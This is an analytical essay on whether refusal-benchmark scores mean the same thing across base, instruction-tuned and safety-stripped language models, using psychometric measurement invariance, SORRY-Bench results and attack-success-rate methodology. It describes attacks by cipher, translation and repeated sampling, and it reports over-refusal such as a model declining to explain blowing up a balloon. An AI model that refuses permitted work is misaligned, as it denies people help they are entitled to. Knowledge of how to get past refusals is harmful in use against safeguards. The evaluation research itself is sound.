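# Whether refusal measures mean the same thing across base, tuned and modified language models

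## What does a refusal score record?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Most models that companies offer to the public are also trained to decline certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. A refusal benchmark measures how often a model declines. Researchers give the model a fixed list of harmful requests, classify each response, and report the percentage refused, which they compare with other models' results.

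Psychologists call the attribute a test is meant to measure its construct. For a refusal benchmark, the construct is a model's disposition to decline harmful requests. The score measures this disposition indirectly, as the percentage of replies to a particular set of prompts that a particular coding rule classifies as refusals. How well it measures the disposition may depend on the kind of model tested.

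### The kinds of model

A base model has learned only to continue text. Given a question, it may produce an answer, five more questions, or the rest of an imaginary forum thread. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further on requests and suitable replies, usually including refusals of harmful requests. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, likewise says that language models can continue any input, but that OpenAI has tuned its own on conversations in which the model plays only the assistant.

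Other people then modify tuned models. A hospital or law firm may train one a little further (fine-tune it) on its own documents, without intending to change its refusals. The result is a domain model. A safety-stripped model is a tuned model whose refusals somebody has deliberately removed, by further training or by editing its weights, the numbers that determine its output.

An agent is a model that acts through tools, inside a program (the scaffold) that passes it tasks and results. The *Model Spec* defines a tool as a program that the model can call, for example to run code or fetch a web page. The scaffold adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again, until the model ends its turn. A harmful request to an agent can therefore lead to a series of actions, some of which are hard to undo, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

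### The parts of a benchmark

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) is a clear example of how a refusal benchmark works. Newer models have since replaced the 56 it tested, but its design is still typical.

Xie and colleagues used 440 unsafe instructions as prompts, ten in each of 44 categories that range from harassment to legal advice, all phrased as commands. Each prompt is placed in a format, which for tuned models includes special markers that separate the user's words from the model's and sometimes a system prompt, a block of standing instructions at the top. Xie and colleagues mostly left out the system prompt. They sampled one response per prompt at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that leaves some of the word choice to chance. A small language model that they had fine-tuned on human labels then coded each response as "fulfilment" or "refusal". This two-way code imposes a threshold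 on answers that actually range from useless to fully usable. The share of the 440 responses coded as fulfilment is the tested model's fulfilment rate, another name for a harmful-compliance rate.

The rates were under 10% for Claude-2 and Gemini-1.5, 30% for GPT-4o, 35% for Llama-3-70b, and above 50% for eight models, including several from the Mistral series.

Changing the prompt can change a refusal score even when the model stays the same. When Xie and colleagues left out the format markers, the fulfilment rates of Llama-2 and Gemma rose by 7 to 30 percentage points, while those of Llama-3 models stayed about the same. Rephrasing the commands as questions lowered the rate for six of eight models, by as much as 13 points.

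A refusal score also depends on the mix of topics. The ten earlier datasets the team examined contained far more prompts on fraud and sexual content than on self-harm, so an average over them mostly reflects the more common topics. Not everyone would consider the 44 categories equally harmful, either. Across all models, requests for harassment succeeded only about 10% of the time. Most models gave legal advice freely, but Gemini-1.5-Flash refused every such request. GPT-4o mostly answered requests for advice on adult content, which earlier GPT models had mostly rejected. Xie and colleagues connect this change to rules OpenAI published in May 2024, which permitted the subject. A higher fulfilment rate in that category may therefore reflect a new view of what is harmful rather than a weaker disposition to refuse harmful requests.

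### From prompt to score

Between a harmful prompt and its code lie five steps:

1. The model treats the text as a request.
2. It recognises that the request is harmful.
3. It declines or goes ahead.
4. If it goes ahead, it is able or unable to produce what the prompt asks for.
5. The judge codes the result.

A model shows a disposition to refuse when it recognizes that a request is harmful and declines for that reason. A refusal score can give the same code to a model that does this, one that never treated the text as a request, and one that attempted the task and failed, though only the first has shown the disposition.

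*SORRY-Bench* counts a response as fulfilment if it provides substantial content that directly assists with the unsafe instruction, and as refusal "in all other cases". Nonsense therefore counts as refusal, as does a reply that merely repeats the prompt or one that opens with "Sure" and then provides no help. The rule is sensible for some purposes, because none of these replies is useful to someone who wants to do harm, but it is a poor measure of whether a model declined.

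Some of the benchmark's own results show that a low fulfillment rate can be a poor measure of caution. Mistral-7b-instruct fulfilled 67% of the prompts in plain English, but only 0 to 2% when Xie and colleagues put them into ciphers. Under the benchmark's scoring rule, this made it one of the most cautious models in the study. The researchers attribute the drop to most models being unable to understand or carry out the encoded instructions. GPT-4o, a more capable model, fulfilled 12 to 16 percentage points more under two of the four ciphers than in plain English.

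Translating the prompts can even reverse how models rank. Mistral-7b-instruct fulfilled 67% of the English prompts and Gemma-7b fulfilled 18%, so Gemma looked much safer. In Malayalam, a language of southern India, Mistral's rate fell to 9% and Gemma's rose to 73%. Xie and colleagues attribute falls like Mistral's to a weak command of such languages. Gemma's rise is harder to interpret, but its better command of Malayalam evidently did not come with the refusals it gave in English. The Malayalam scores alone would mislead an analyst about which model tends to refuse.

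Ordinary usage also blurs the distinction between inability and refusal. The 2025 *Model Spec* states that a model given an instruction beyond its capabilities should be open about this and follow any remaining instructions, or "simply refuse to comply" if it has no way to proceed.

A genuine decline need not involve any recognition of harm or look like a refusal. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, separated the stock statement in safety-training refusals ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") from the rationale, which explains what is wrong with the request. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions plus 256 safety examples, and varied which of the two the safety examples contained. When trained on both, Llama-3.1-8B declined to explain how to blow up a balloon, apparently because it had learned to react to the words "blow up".

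With rationales alone, the same base model complied with 71% of the harmless but alarming-sounding questions in one test set, against 39% with both ingredients. Its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one benchmark and rose from 2% to 6% on another. To a question about blowing up a house it replied that this was illegal and dangerous and suggested professional help, with no "sorry" and no "I can't". A judge that searches for stock phrases would miss that refusal. (How often judges of different types go wrong is a large subject of its own.)

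### Three rates that do not add up

Researchers report at least three quantities from such tests. The refusal rate is the share of prompts for which the model's response is coded as declining. The harmful-compliance rate is the share of harmful prompts for which the response provides what was requested. It is called the attack success rate when the prompts are adversarial, meaning written to get past a model's training. The rate of harmful content is the share of responses that contain harmful material, whether or not it was requested.

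The refusal rate equals 100% minus the harmful-compliance rate only if every response either declines or complies. *SORRY-Bench* gets this two-way split by counting responses that do neither as refusals.

Suppose a model treats a prompt as a request with probability *t*, then goes ahead with probability *g*, and then succeeds with probability *a*. The probability that it complies is *c* = *t* × *g* × *a*, and the probability that it declines is *r* = *t* × (1 − *g*).

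- Model X treats every prompt as a request, goes ahead with a quarter of them and succeeds in 80% of its attempts. So *c* = 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and *r* = 0.75.
- Model Y treats half the prompts as requests, goes ahead with 80% of those and succeeds in half of its attempts. So *c* = 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.20, and *r* = 0.10.

Both models have a harmful-compliance rate of 20%, so the *SORRY-Bench* rule would give both a refusal rate of 80%, even though Model X declined three prompts in four and Model Y one in ten. If Model Y became more capable, with *a* rising from 0.5 to 1, its harmful compliance would double even if it declined prompts just as often.

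The rate of harmful content can also differ from the other two rates. An off-topic continuation can contain abuse that the prompt never requested, and compliance can be fairly harmless, as with much of the legal advice in *SORRY-Bench*. The table shows how some common responses to a harmful prompt would count.

| Response | Declines? | Gives what the prompt asks for? | Harmful content? | *SORRY-Bench* code |
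|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock apology and nothing more | Yes | No | No | Refusal |
| Explanation of the harm, no apology | Yes | No | No | Refusal |
| Off-topic continuation | No | No | Possibly | Refusal |
| Failed attempt or nonsense | No | No | Usually not | Refusal |
| Apology, then full instructions | In words only | Yes | Yes | Fulfilment |
| General overview, details withheld | Partly | Partly | Depends on the policy | Could go either way |
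| Full answer | No | Yes | Usually | Fulfilment |

### Safe completions

The general overview with its details withheld used to be an awkward borderline case. It has since become something that developers train for.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI changed its safety training with GPT-5. Earlier models, including o3, had learned to judge the request, complying if it looked innocent and refusing outright if it looked malicious. This worked poorly for dual-use questions, whose answers have both legitimate and dangerous uses. For example, o3 fully answered a question about firing circuits for fireworks when it was worded in neutral technical language, but refused to give the same information when the wording sounded slightly more suspicious.

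The newer training evaluates the model's answer, and refusal is no longer the target. The model learns to choose between a direct answer, a "safe completion" that stays general and leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and points to alternatives. In the reinforcement-learning stage, where the model is rewarded for its own outputs, each response gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, *h* × *s*. A clearly unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little because it is unhelpful.

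To test the change, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of one model that were meant to differ only in their safety training. They ran both on about 9,000 prompts drawn from ChatGPT use, with four responses to each prompt. On malicious prompts, the two versions were about equally safe, but the safe-completion version's safe responses scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a scale of 1 to 4. On dual-use prompts, the safe-completion version was also safer. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared the versions on another set of prompts. They rated the two similarly for safety (0.90 against 0.87), but judged the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other version more helpful in 30%.

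This makes refusal rates hard to compare across generations of tuned models. On malicious prompts the two versions broke policy about equally often, but one tended to refuse and stop, while the other explained, warned and offered something else. A refusal rate could show a wide gap between them, and which one scored higher would depend on how the judge treats a partial answer. A phrase-matching rule counts a partial answer as a refusal if it begins with "Sorry". Under *SORRY-Bench*, the result would depend on whether general guidance counts as "substantial". Yuan and colleagues avoided the problem by grading safety and helpfulness separately, though their helpfulness scale doesn't distinguish a flat refusal from an off-topic reply, since both receive a 1.

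Harmful-compliance rates have the same problem, because the standard of harm changed at the same time. OpenAI's earlier policy on wrongdoing required models to refuse anything close to advice or instructions. Under the newer policy, the test is whether a response would materially lower the barrier to harmful action, so a broad overview of how car thieves work is acceptable. A judge applying the old policy would mark that overview as a violation. Binary scoring also counts all unsafe responses alike, although their severity differs between models. Among the unsafe responses to 620 prompts related to biological risk, graders rated 42.7% of o3's as moderately or highly harmful, against 14.7% of GPT-5's.

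*ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on steering models towards constructive alternatives, describes a growing line of research that, like OpenAI's work, replaces bare refusals with explanations and safer options. The paper's own method does not change the boundary of what to refuse.

OpenAI's rules have also moved further from a list of things to refuse. The 2025 *Model Spec* still referred to categories of instruction that "require refusal or safe completion". The October 2026 version centres on five values, including harm minimisation, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. Minimising harm now means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering foreseeable consequences, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), and a new passage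 covers how the model should use earlier conversations and stored memories to interpret what a person wants. Benchmark prompts usually come without earlier conversations or stored memories.

The practical change may be modest. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions of the Model Spec in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect the document. Even so, a model that follows either version closely will often do something other than refuse or comply, and a coding scheme with only those two categories cannot record that.

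Suppose a base model complies with 40% of the prompts in a benchmark, its instruction-tuned version with 10%, and a safety-stripped copy of that version with 90%. Tuning may have created a disposition to decline and stripping may have destroyed it, but the scores could also differ for other reasons. The base model may have treated many of the prompts as something other than requests, and the stripped copy may have lost some ability along with its refusals. Psychometricians, who study the measurement of mental attributes, would ask for evidence of measurement invariance before treating a difference in score between two kinds of model as a difference in one attribute. Measurement invariance means roughly that equal dispositions yield equal scores in every group.

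## What would make a score mean the same thing in two groups of models?

The exact definition of measurement invariance comes from the testing of people. Here each model is a test-taker, each prompt is an item, and the groups are kinds of model, such as base and instruction-tuned. Psychometricians represent a construct, such as the disposition to refuse, with a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that they infer from the pattern of responses. Call the latent variable *η* (eta), the score *x* and the group *g*. The score is measurement invariant if, for all values of the three,

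*F*(*x* | *η*, *g*) = *F*(*x* | *η*)

*F* is the distribution of scores, and the upright bar means "given". So once an analyst knows how strong a model's disposition is, learning whether the model is base or tuned should not help them predict its score any better.

Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, made the definition standard and credited it to Gideon Mellenbergh. Jöreskog (1970), in *Simultaneous Factor Analysis in Several Populations*, had already developed part of the statistical method by showing how to fit one statistical model to several groups at once while forcing chosen parts of it to be equal across groups.

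Groups can differ in *η* without violating the definition. Tuned models may well have a stronger disposition to refuse than base models, and an invariant test would then give them higher scores. The definition excludes only systematic score differences between models with equal dispositions. It also applies only to the groups being compared. Meredith notes that a test could be invariant between women and men but not between age groups within each sex. Likewise, invariance between base and tuned models would not guarantee invariance between two developers' tuned models.

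### Four levels of invariance

To check the definition against data, researchers need a model of how the disposition produces scores. The simplest is a straight line:

*x* = *τ* + *λη* + *ε*

Let the score *x* be the share of prompts on one topic, say fraud, that a model declines. The intercept *τ* (tau) is the expected score of a model at *η* = 0. The loading *λ* (lambda) is the rise in the expected score when *η* rises by one unit. Everything else that affects the score, including chance, goes into *ε* (epsilon), which averages zero. The latent variable *η* has no natural unit, so analysts choose one, often by setting its average to 0 and its standard deviation to 1 in a reference group.

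A full test has several such topics, each with its own intercept, loading and error. Psychometricians distinguish four levels of invariance, and each level also requires the conditions above it in the table.

| Level | What must be equal in every group | What analysts can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items reflect which latent variables | The general structure |
| Metric | The loadings *λ* | Differences within groups, and relationships with other variables |
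| Scalar | The intercepts *τ* | Group averages |
| Strict | The variance of *ε* | The chances that individual test-takers reach a cutoff |

Configural invariance would fail if, for example, responses to fraud, weapons and harassment prompts all reflected one disposition in tuned models but two unrelated ones in base models. The two groups would then have no single *η* to compare.

Suppose the structure is the same in both groups and *λ* = 0.2 in each, but *τ* is 0.5 in tuned models and 0.3 in base models. A tuned model and a base model that both have *η* = 0 would have expected scores of 50% and 30%. Their dispositions are equal, so the whole 20-point gap comes from the intercepts. Scalar invariance fails but metric invariance holds, so differences in disposition within one group can still be compared with those in the other. If a change in training raises both models' scores by 10 points,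 it has strengthened both dispositions by half a unit. An analyst could also compare how steeply disposition rises with model size in the two groups.

If the loading in base models is instead 0.1, raising *η* from 0 to 1 takes a tuned model from 50% to 70% but a base model only from 30% to 40%, half as far. The gap between models with the same disposition then varies with *η*, from 30 points at *η* = 1 to zero at *η* = −2, where both score 10%. A base model at *η* = 2 scores 50%, the same as a tuned model at *η* = 0, although its disposition is much stronger.

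Averages inherit these problems. If *κ* (kappa) is the average disposition in a group, the group's average score is *τ* + *λκ*. The difference between tuned (T) and base (B) models is therefore

(*τ*<sub>T</sub> − *τ*<sub>B</sub>) + (*λ*<sub>T</sub>*κ*<sub>T</sub> − *λ*<sub>B</sub>*κ*<sub>B</sub>)

If the intercepts and loadings are equal, this reduces to *λ*(*κ*<sub>T</sub> − *κ*<sub>B</sub>), which depends on the groups only through their dispositions. Comparing averages therefore requires scalar invariance.

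In research on people, *Measurement invariance of the PROMIS emotional distress and subjective well-being domains* compared autistic adolescents with the general population. The scales for depression and positive affect reached scalar invariance, so researchers can compare the two groups' averages. The scales for anger and psychological stress reached only metric invariance, so researchers can use them to track change among autistic adolescents but not to find out which group is angrier.

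A refusal rate is a raw average over items. According to *Analyzing Observed Composite Differences Across Groups*, unequal intercepts substantially distort differences between such averages, while unequal loadings distort them only slightly. Unequal loadings may matter more for language models, because their effect in the formula above grows as a group's average disposition moves away from zero, and base and safety-stripped models could lie very far from the tuned models that set the scale.

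Strict invariance matters most when people use scores to make decisions about individual test-takers. Suppose a developer releases only models that refuse at least 90% of a benchmark's prompts, and two models from different groups each have an expected score of 85%. If scores vary around the expected value with a standard deviation of 2 points in the first group and 6 points in the second, the model from the first group reaches 90% less than 1% of the time, and the model from the second does so about 20% of the time. Meredith argued for this reason that fair selection of employees or students requires strict invariance. Wu, Li and Zumbo consider it necessary for any comparison of a construct between groups, though many researchers accept weaker forms of invariance.

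### Prompts with a yes-or-no code

A straight line suits a percentage better than a single prompt, which a model either declines or doesn't. For pass/fail items, psychometricians use item response theory (IRT), a family of models of the chance that a test-taker passes an item. The two-parameter model is

*P* = *σ*(*a*(*θ* − *b*)), where *σ*(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>)

The function *σ* turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and *θ* (theta) is the conventional symbol here for the latent variable *η*. A model passes an item by declining a harmful request. The difficulty *b* is the disposition at which a model has an even chance of declining, so an innocently worded harmful request would have a high *b*. The discrimination *a* sets how sharply the chance of declining rises around that point.

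Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993) applied confirmatory factor analysis and item response theory to mood ratings from Minnesota and China. The same questions about invariance arise in both methods. A failure of metric invariance in factor analysis corresponds to unequal item discrimination (*a*) in item response theory, and a failure of scalar invariance corresponds to unequal item difficulty (*b*).

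Suppose a prompt has *a* = 1.5 and two models have the same disposition to decline, *θ* = 0.5. If *b* is 0 in the first model's group and 1 in the second's, the first model has a *σ*(0.75), or 68%, chance of declining, and the second has a *σ*(−0.75), or 32%, chance. The chances differ because the prompt is harder to decline for models in the second group.

The straight-line model and the two-parameter model are closely related. Meredith treats a pass/fail item as a continuous tendency cut at a threshold *c*. If the tendency is *τ* + *λη* + *ε*, and *ε* is normally distributed with standard deviation *s*, then *a* is proportional to *λ*/*s*, and *b* = (*c* − *τ*)/*λ*. A lower intercept therefore makes the prompt harder to decline, and a different loading changes both *a* and *b*. A larger *s* lowers *a* even when the loading is the same, so if one kind of model responds more erratically,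 its curve will be flatter for that reason alone. This is why Meredith holds that pass/fail items behave identically across groups only if the underlying tendency is strictly invariant.

Many coding schemes have more than two categories, such as full compliance, partial compliance and refusal. When the categories are ordered, there is a threshold between each neighbouring pair, and threshold invariance means that these thresholds are equal in every group. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, calls threshold invariance the usual standard for language model responses, because most of them are ordinal.

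Suppose again that *a* = 1.5 and *θ* = 0.5. In one group, the threshold between full and partial compliance is at −0.5 and the threshold between partial compliance and refusal is at 1. A model in this group complies fully 18% of the time, complies partially 50% of the time and refuses 32% of the time. In another group, the lower threshold is at 0.5 and the upper one is still at 1. A model with the same disposition in this group complies fully 50% of the time, complies partially 18% of the time and still refuses 32% of the time. An analyst would find a large difference between the two models by counting only full compliance, but none by counting only refusals. OpenAI's move from refusals to safe completions could shift thresholds in this way, since it was meant to change what models do between complying and refusing.

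### Items that behave differently

Differential item functioning (DIF) occurs when groups matched on the latent variable pass an item at different rates. It is uniform when the same group has the higher pass rate at every level of *θ*, as with equal *a* and unequal *b*. It is non-uniform when the size or direction of the gap depends on *θ*, which happens when *a* differs. For example, let *b* = 0 in both groups, with *a* = 1.5 in tuned models and 0.5 in base models. At *θ* = 1, a tuned model declines 82% of the time and a base model 62%. At *θ* = −1, the tuned model declines less often than the base model, at 18% compared with 38%. An analyst who averaged over all levels of *θ* could miss the difference because these opposite gaps can cancel out.

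Borsboom (2006), in *When Does Measurement Invariance Matter?*, discusses five research teams that each analysed the same data from English and Spanish speakers who had taken the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of cognitive functioning. The teams used different methods and agreed on only nine of the 21 items. All of them found no DIF in five of these, such as naming the year, and all found DIF in the other four. Three of those four were easier for English speakers, including naming the state they were in. The fourth, repeating "no ifs, ands, or buts", was easier for Spanish speakers because the Spanish translation is much less of a tongue-twister. The biases nearly cancelled over the whole test, so the total scores were almost unbiased. Borsboom warns that removing the four worst items could have upset this balance and made the total more biased.

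The cause of DIF also determines which comparisons it distorts. Borsboom suggests that the item about the state may partly reflect education, which varies within each language group as well as between them. If so, the item also distorts rankings within a group. A phrase that is merely harder to say in English puts all English speakers at a disadvantage, but it can still help rank them against each other. Meredith similarly attributes much item bias to additional latent variables that the analyst has ignored.

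Ability is an obvious candidate in refusal tests for such a variable, since a judge may code a failed attempt as a refusal. Because ability varies among base models and among tuned models, it could distort rankings within both groups. Suppose instead that every base model gets plain-text prompts, and this format changes all their responses to an item equally. Base and tuned models would be hard to compare on that item, but the ranking among the base models could still be sound.

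#### Anchor items

To match models on *θ*, an analyst first has to put both groups on one scale using anchor items, which the analyst assumes or has shown to behave alike in all groups. In the medical example, one team based its anchor set on items that seemed free of DIF, including the five that everyone agreed on. Borsboom considers the set successful, but notes that another team found bias in one of the anchor items beyond those five.

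The need for anchors creates a problem that more data cannot solve, because the two-parameter model depends on *θ* and *b* only through their difference, *θ* − *b*. If *a* = 1.5 and base models decline a prompt 32% of the time, *θ* could be 0.5 with *b* = 1, or −0.5 with *b* = 0. The data therefore look the same whether every prompt is one unit harder for base models to decline or their disposition is one unit weaker. DIF tests can detect prompts that behave differently from the rest, but not a shift that affects all the prompts equally.

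Such a shift is quite plausible for refusal. If base models are less likely to treat any text as a request, that could affect every prompt in a benchmark, and all the prompts could still pass a DIF test. An analyst would need a reason from outside the scores to believe that the anchors work the same way in both kinds of model.

Full invariance is rare, so psychometricians often settle for partial invariance. They hold the parameters of unbiased items equal across groups, let those of biased items differ, and estimate each group's average disposition from the combined statistical model. Borsboom accepts this as a basis for comparing latent averages. It does not make ordinary refusal rates comparable, because they still count biased prompts the same way as the others.

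### Testing for invariance

Researchers usually test the levels in order with multi-group confirmatory factor analysis, which fits a structure chosen in advance to all groups at once. They first fit the configural model, in which the loadings and intercepts can differ between groups. They then force the loadings to be equal, then the intercepts, then the error variances, and check each time whether the fit gets noticeably worse. Meredith emphasises that testing the intercepts requires the groups' average scores as well as the correlations between items.

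The chi-square statistic measures the mismatch between the data and a fitted model. Equality constraints cannot lower it, and they give the model more degrees of freedom because fewer parameters are left to estimate. Researchers test whether the constraints increase chi-square by more than chance would explain, given the extra degrees of freedom. Alternatively, they look at the change in the comparative fit index (CFI), which measures, from 0 to 1, how much better a model fits than a baseline in which the items are unrelated. By a common rule of thumb, invariance at that level is doubtful if the CFI drops by more than 0.01.

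The chi-square test and the change in CFI can disagree sharply. *Psychometric validation and measurement invariance of the Health-Promoting Lifestyle Profile II* tested a questionnaire on university students in Honduras. Forcing the loadings to be equal for both sexes raised chi-square by 930 for 46 extra degrees of freedom, when an increase of about 63 would have been significant at the usual 5% level. But the CFI fell only from 0.968 to 0.967, and the researchers concluded that metric invariance held.

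Applying the cutoffs also takes judgement. In *Personal Recovery in the General Population*, a study of people with and without mental disorders, requiring equal thresholds lowered the CFI by 0.011. This was just over the limit, but the researchers accepted scalar invariance because other fit measures stayed within their limits.

Hayduk (2016), in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments*, criticises the widespread failure to test the configural model, the starting point for invariance testing, properly before adding constraints. If that model's basic structure is wrong, a small change in fit after adding them means little.

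When a level fails, analysts look for the items responsible. Cheung (2025), in *Measurement Invariance*, lists three common methods. Modification indices estimate how much dropping a particular constraint would improve the fit. With the alignment method, analysts search for the solution with the fewest large differences between groups. Direct comparison tests the differences between the groups' estimates for each item.

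Borsboom doubts that there is a right criterion for differential item functioning (DIF). Invariance requires a difference of exactly zero, which hardly ever occurs, so a large enough sample would probably show DIF in every item of every test. He suggests asking how large the bias is compared with the effect under study. A bias of five percentage points would hardly matter when comparing compliance rates of 10% and 90%, but would be serious when comparing rates of 10% and 14%.

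#### Why the usual cutoffs may not suit models

Researchers developed these conventions for questionnaires answered by hundreds or thousands of separate people. Groups of language models differ from such samples in ways that affect the tests.

The sample size is partly up to the researcher, who can collect many responses to the same prompt from one language model. Chi-square grows with the number of respondents for any given mismatch, so an analyst who counted every response as a separate test-taker could make almost any difference significant. Lin warns against treating such dependent responses as independent observations.

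Counting each model once solves only part of the problem, because many models are closely related. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, point out that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them built on very few pretrained ones. Suppose a study includes 60 models, ten from each of six families, and scores within a family correlate at 0.8. A standard formula for clustered samples gives an effective sample size of 60 / (1 + 9 × 0.8), or about seven. Sühr and colleagues also consider it an open question what population a sample of models should represent, and whether one model is an individual or a population.

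Scores may also vary too little to test whether loadings are equal. Factor analysis estimates loadings from how scores on different items vary together. If every safety-stripped model in a study complies with nearly every prompt, their scores barely vary and the test would be uninformative. Prompts that only some models in each group refuse would be more useful.

Invariance tests could still be used on language models, but a rule such as "CFI may fall by 0.01" would first need checking, for example on simulated data with the same number of models, family structure and share of refusals as the real study.

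### Personality tests for language models

In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave human personality tests to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are now old models. The tests had problems at the first level.

One study began with a 50-item personality questionnaire that about a million people had answered. Some items are reversed, so an extravert should agree with one statement and disagree with its opposite. The models often agreed with both. After the reversed items were rescored, the average gap between them and the ordinary items on a five-point scale was close to zero for people, 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for the other two models. GPT-4's gap was larger than that of 89% of people, which is not statistically significant.

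The team then used a 60-item test designed to measure five separate traits. The models gave almost the same answers every time, which left too little variation for factor analysis. To create more, the researchers asked each model to answer as 100 characters, each with a short description. In another version, they created variation by fixing the first answer.

In human data, the items form five clean blocks, one for each trait. None of the models reproduced this pattern in any version of the experiment. With the characters, the full five-trait structure had a comparative fit index (CFI) between 0.24 and 0.58, depending on the model and the setup. Researchers usually want at least 0.95.

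The five-factor structure also fitted human responses to the 50-item questionnaire poorly, with a CFI of only 0.71. People and models differed more clearly when the team divided each trait of the longer test into three parts, which gave a CFI of 0.90 for people and 0.39 to 0.61 for the models. Adding a factor for the general tendency to agree produced an acceptable or nearly acceptable fit for the human data, but the calculation failed to reach a solution for any of the models.

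Sühr and colleagues therefore did not go on to test for equal loadings and intercepts. Asking whether a trait affects an item equally in two groups is useful only if the proposed traits describe both groups.

Cronbach's alpha, a simpler and popular measure of how closely a test's items are related, would not have revealed any of this. It was 0.94 for Llama 2 in one setup and 0.87 for people. The formula assumes a suitable factor structure, so a high alpha cannot show that the structure exists.

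The experiment's implications for refusal tests are less clear. Its "population" was one model playing 100 characters, which may not resemble 100 different models. Lin notes that a poor fit doesn't necessarily mean that language models lack the construct, because the method may suit them badly. Base and tuned models are also more similar to each other than either is to people.

Even so, Sühr and colleagues (2026) argue against assuming invariance between language models. Their example is MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge benchmark with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Training a model on law would raise its average score, but it would be absurd to conclude that its general intelligence had increased. Similarly, a developer could raise a model's refusal rate by training it to refuse requests on the harmful topics that fill most of the benchmark, even if the model became no more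 inclined to refuse anything else.

### Does the score reflect a real disposition?

Even if a refusal test passed every test of invariance, it might not measure what it is supposed to. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores.

Equal loadings and intercepts cannot establish either condition, because they could also occur if all the items measured something else. A benchmark could, for example, put every harmful prompt into a cipher and count every useless reply as a refusal. Its scores might reflect a single latent variable, with identical loadings and intercepts in base, tuned and safety-stripped models. The test would then be invariant, but the variable could be the inability to read ciphers rather than the disposition to refuse.

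A refusal rate can summarise a model's responses without measuring a disposition that causes them. Borsboom makes a similar point about personality research in *The attack of the psychometricians* (2006). Personality researchers often find five components in questionnaire data and interpret them as five biologically based tendencies that cause behaviour. Borsboom objects that their method, principal component analysis, cannot justify this interpretation because it builds the components out of the observations, which makes them summaries and not causes. Similarly, "This model declined 80% of these prompts" can be true whether or not the model has a general disposition to refuse, but if the rate is only a summary, it supports no conclusion about other prompts.

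A latent variable that explains differences between models does not have to correspond to anything inside one of them. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, argue that such a variable can be a real cause of differences between people without describing how any one person arrives at an answer. By the same reasoning, 200 language models might fit a single scale of refusal even if some decline because they recognise harm and others because they react to alarming words. Researchers would have to study how the individual models work to tell which is happening in each.

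This requirement that the attribute exist and cause the scores is stricter than the older view of Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who judged a test largely by whether its scores relate to other measures as theory predicts. Such correlations are useful, but two refusal benchmarks that both count inability as refusal would correlate well with each other. Borsboom and colleagues therefore want validation research to focus on the process that leads from the attribute to the score.

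Language models are in some ways better subjects for such research than people because, as Sühr and colleagues point out, researchers can change a prompt or a model's training and observe the effect directly. To study refusal, researchers could vary how harmful a request is while keeping its wording and difficulty as similar as possible. If a model declines the harmful version but answers the harmless one competently, the refusal is unlikely to come from inability or from a failure to treat the text as a request. Running the same experiment on each kind of model would show whether harmfulness affects the scores in all of them, which comparing refusal rates alone cannot show.

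## How much of the score comes from the judge and the scoring rule?

Invariance tests start from coded responses, so mistakes in the coding affect their results. If a judge wrongly marks more of one model's responses as harmful, that model will seem less inclined to refuse than another model that behaves identically. The score also depends on the rule for turning the codes into a percentage, which researchers can change while still calling the result an attack success rate.

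### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate like the survival rate in a drug trial. Doctors use the survival rate among the trial's patients to estimate the probability of survival in a wider population. Statisticians call that probability the estimand. Likewise, the success rate on 100 prompts estimates the probability that a certain kind of request will get a harmful response under certain conditions.

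To define that probability, researchers have to specify a population of harmful requests, a criterion for success, and the conditions of the test, including the number of attempts. The benchmark's prompts then stand in for the population, and the judge for the criterion. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two success rates are comparable if it makes sense to compare the quantities they estimate and each rate validly measures its own quantity.

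Published success rates sometimes can't be compared directly because researchers measured them differently. In one study that the team re-examined, two attack methods scored 89% and 31% on Llama 2 13B. For the first method, the researchers had collected 392 responses to each prompt, used a scoring model to pick the one that looked most harmful, and given only that one to the judge. For the second method, they had judged a single response to each prompt.

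If a model has a 1% chance of complying with a prompt on each attempt, the chance that it complies at least once in 392 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99<sup>392</sup>, or about 98%. A model that declines the request 99 times in 100 would therefore almost certainly fail under the first rule but pass under the second.

When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment, the success rate for single responses was about 20% under nearly all the sampling settings they tried. The share of prompts with at least one success in 49 attempts rose sharply as the settings allowed more randomness. Greater randomness made many prompts less likely to succeed, but it gave a small chance to others that had practically none, which is often enough to produce a success in 49 attempts.

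The number of responses scored per prompt could distort comparisons between kinds of model. Suppose Model P always complies with a fifth of the prompts and never with the rest, while Model Q complies with every prompt a fifth of the time. Both score 20% on single responses. If any of ten responses can count, P still scores 20% but Q scores 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 89%. Both rules are legitimate, but the single-response rule measures typical behavior, while the any-of-ten rule measures the risk from a user who keeps trying. A comparison therefore has to use the same rule for both models and claim only what that rule measures.

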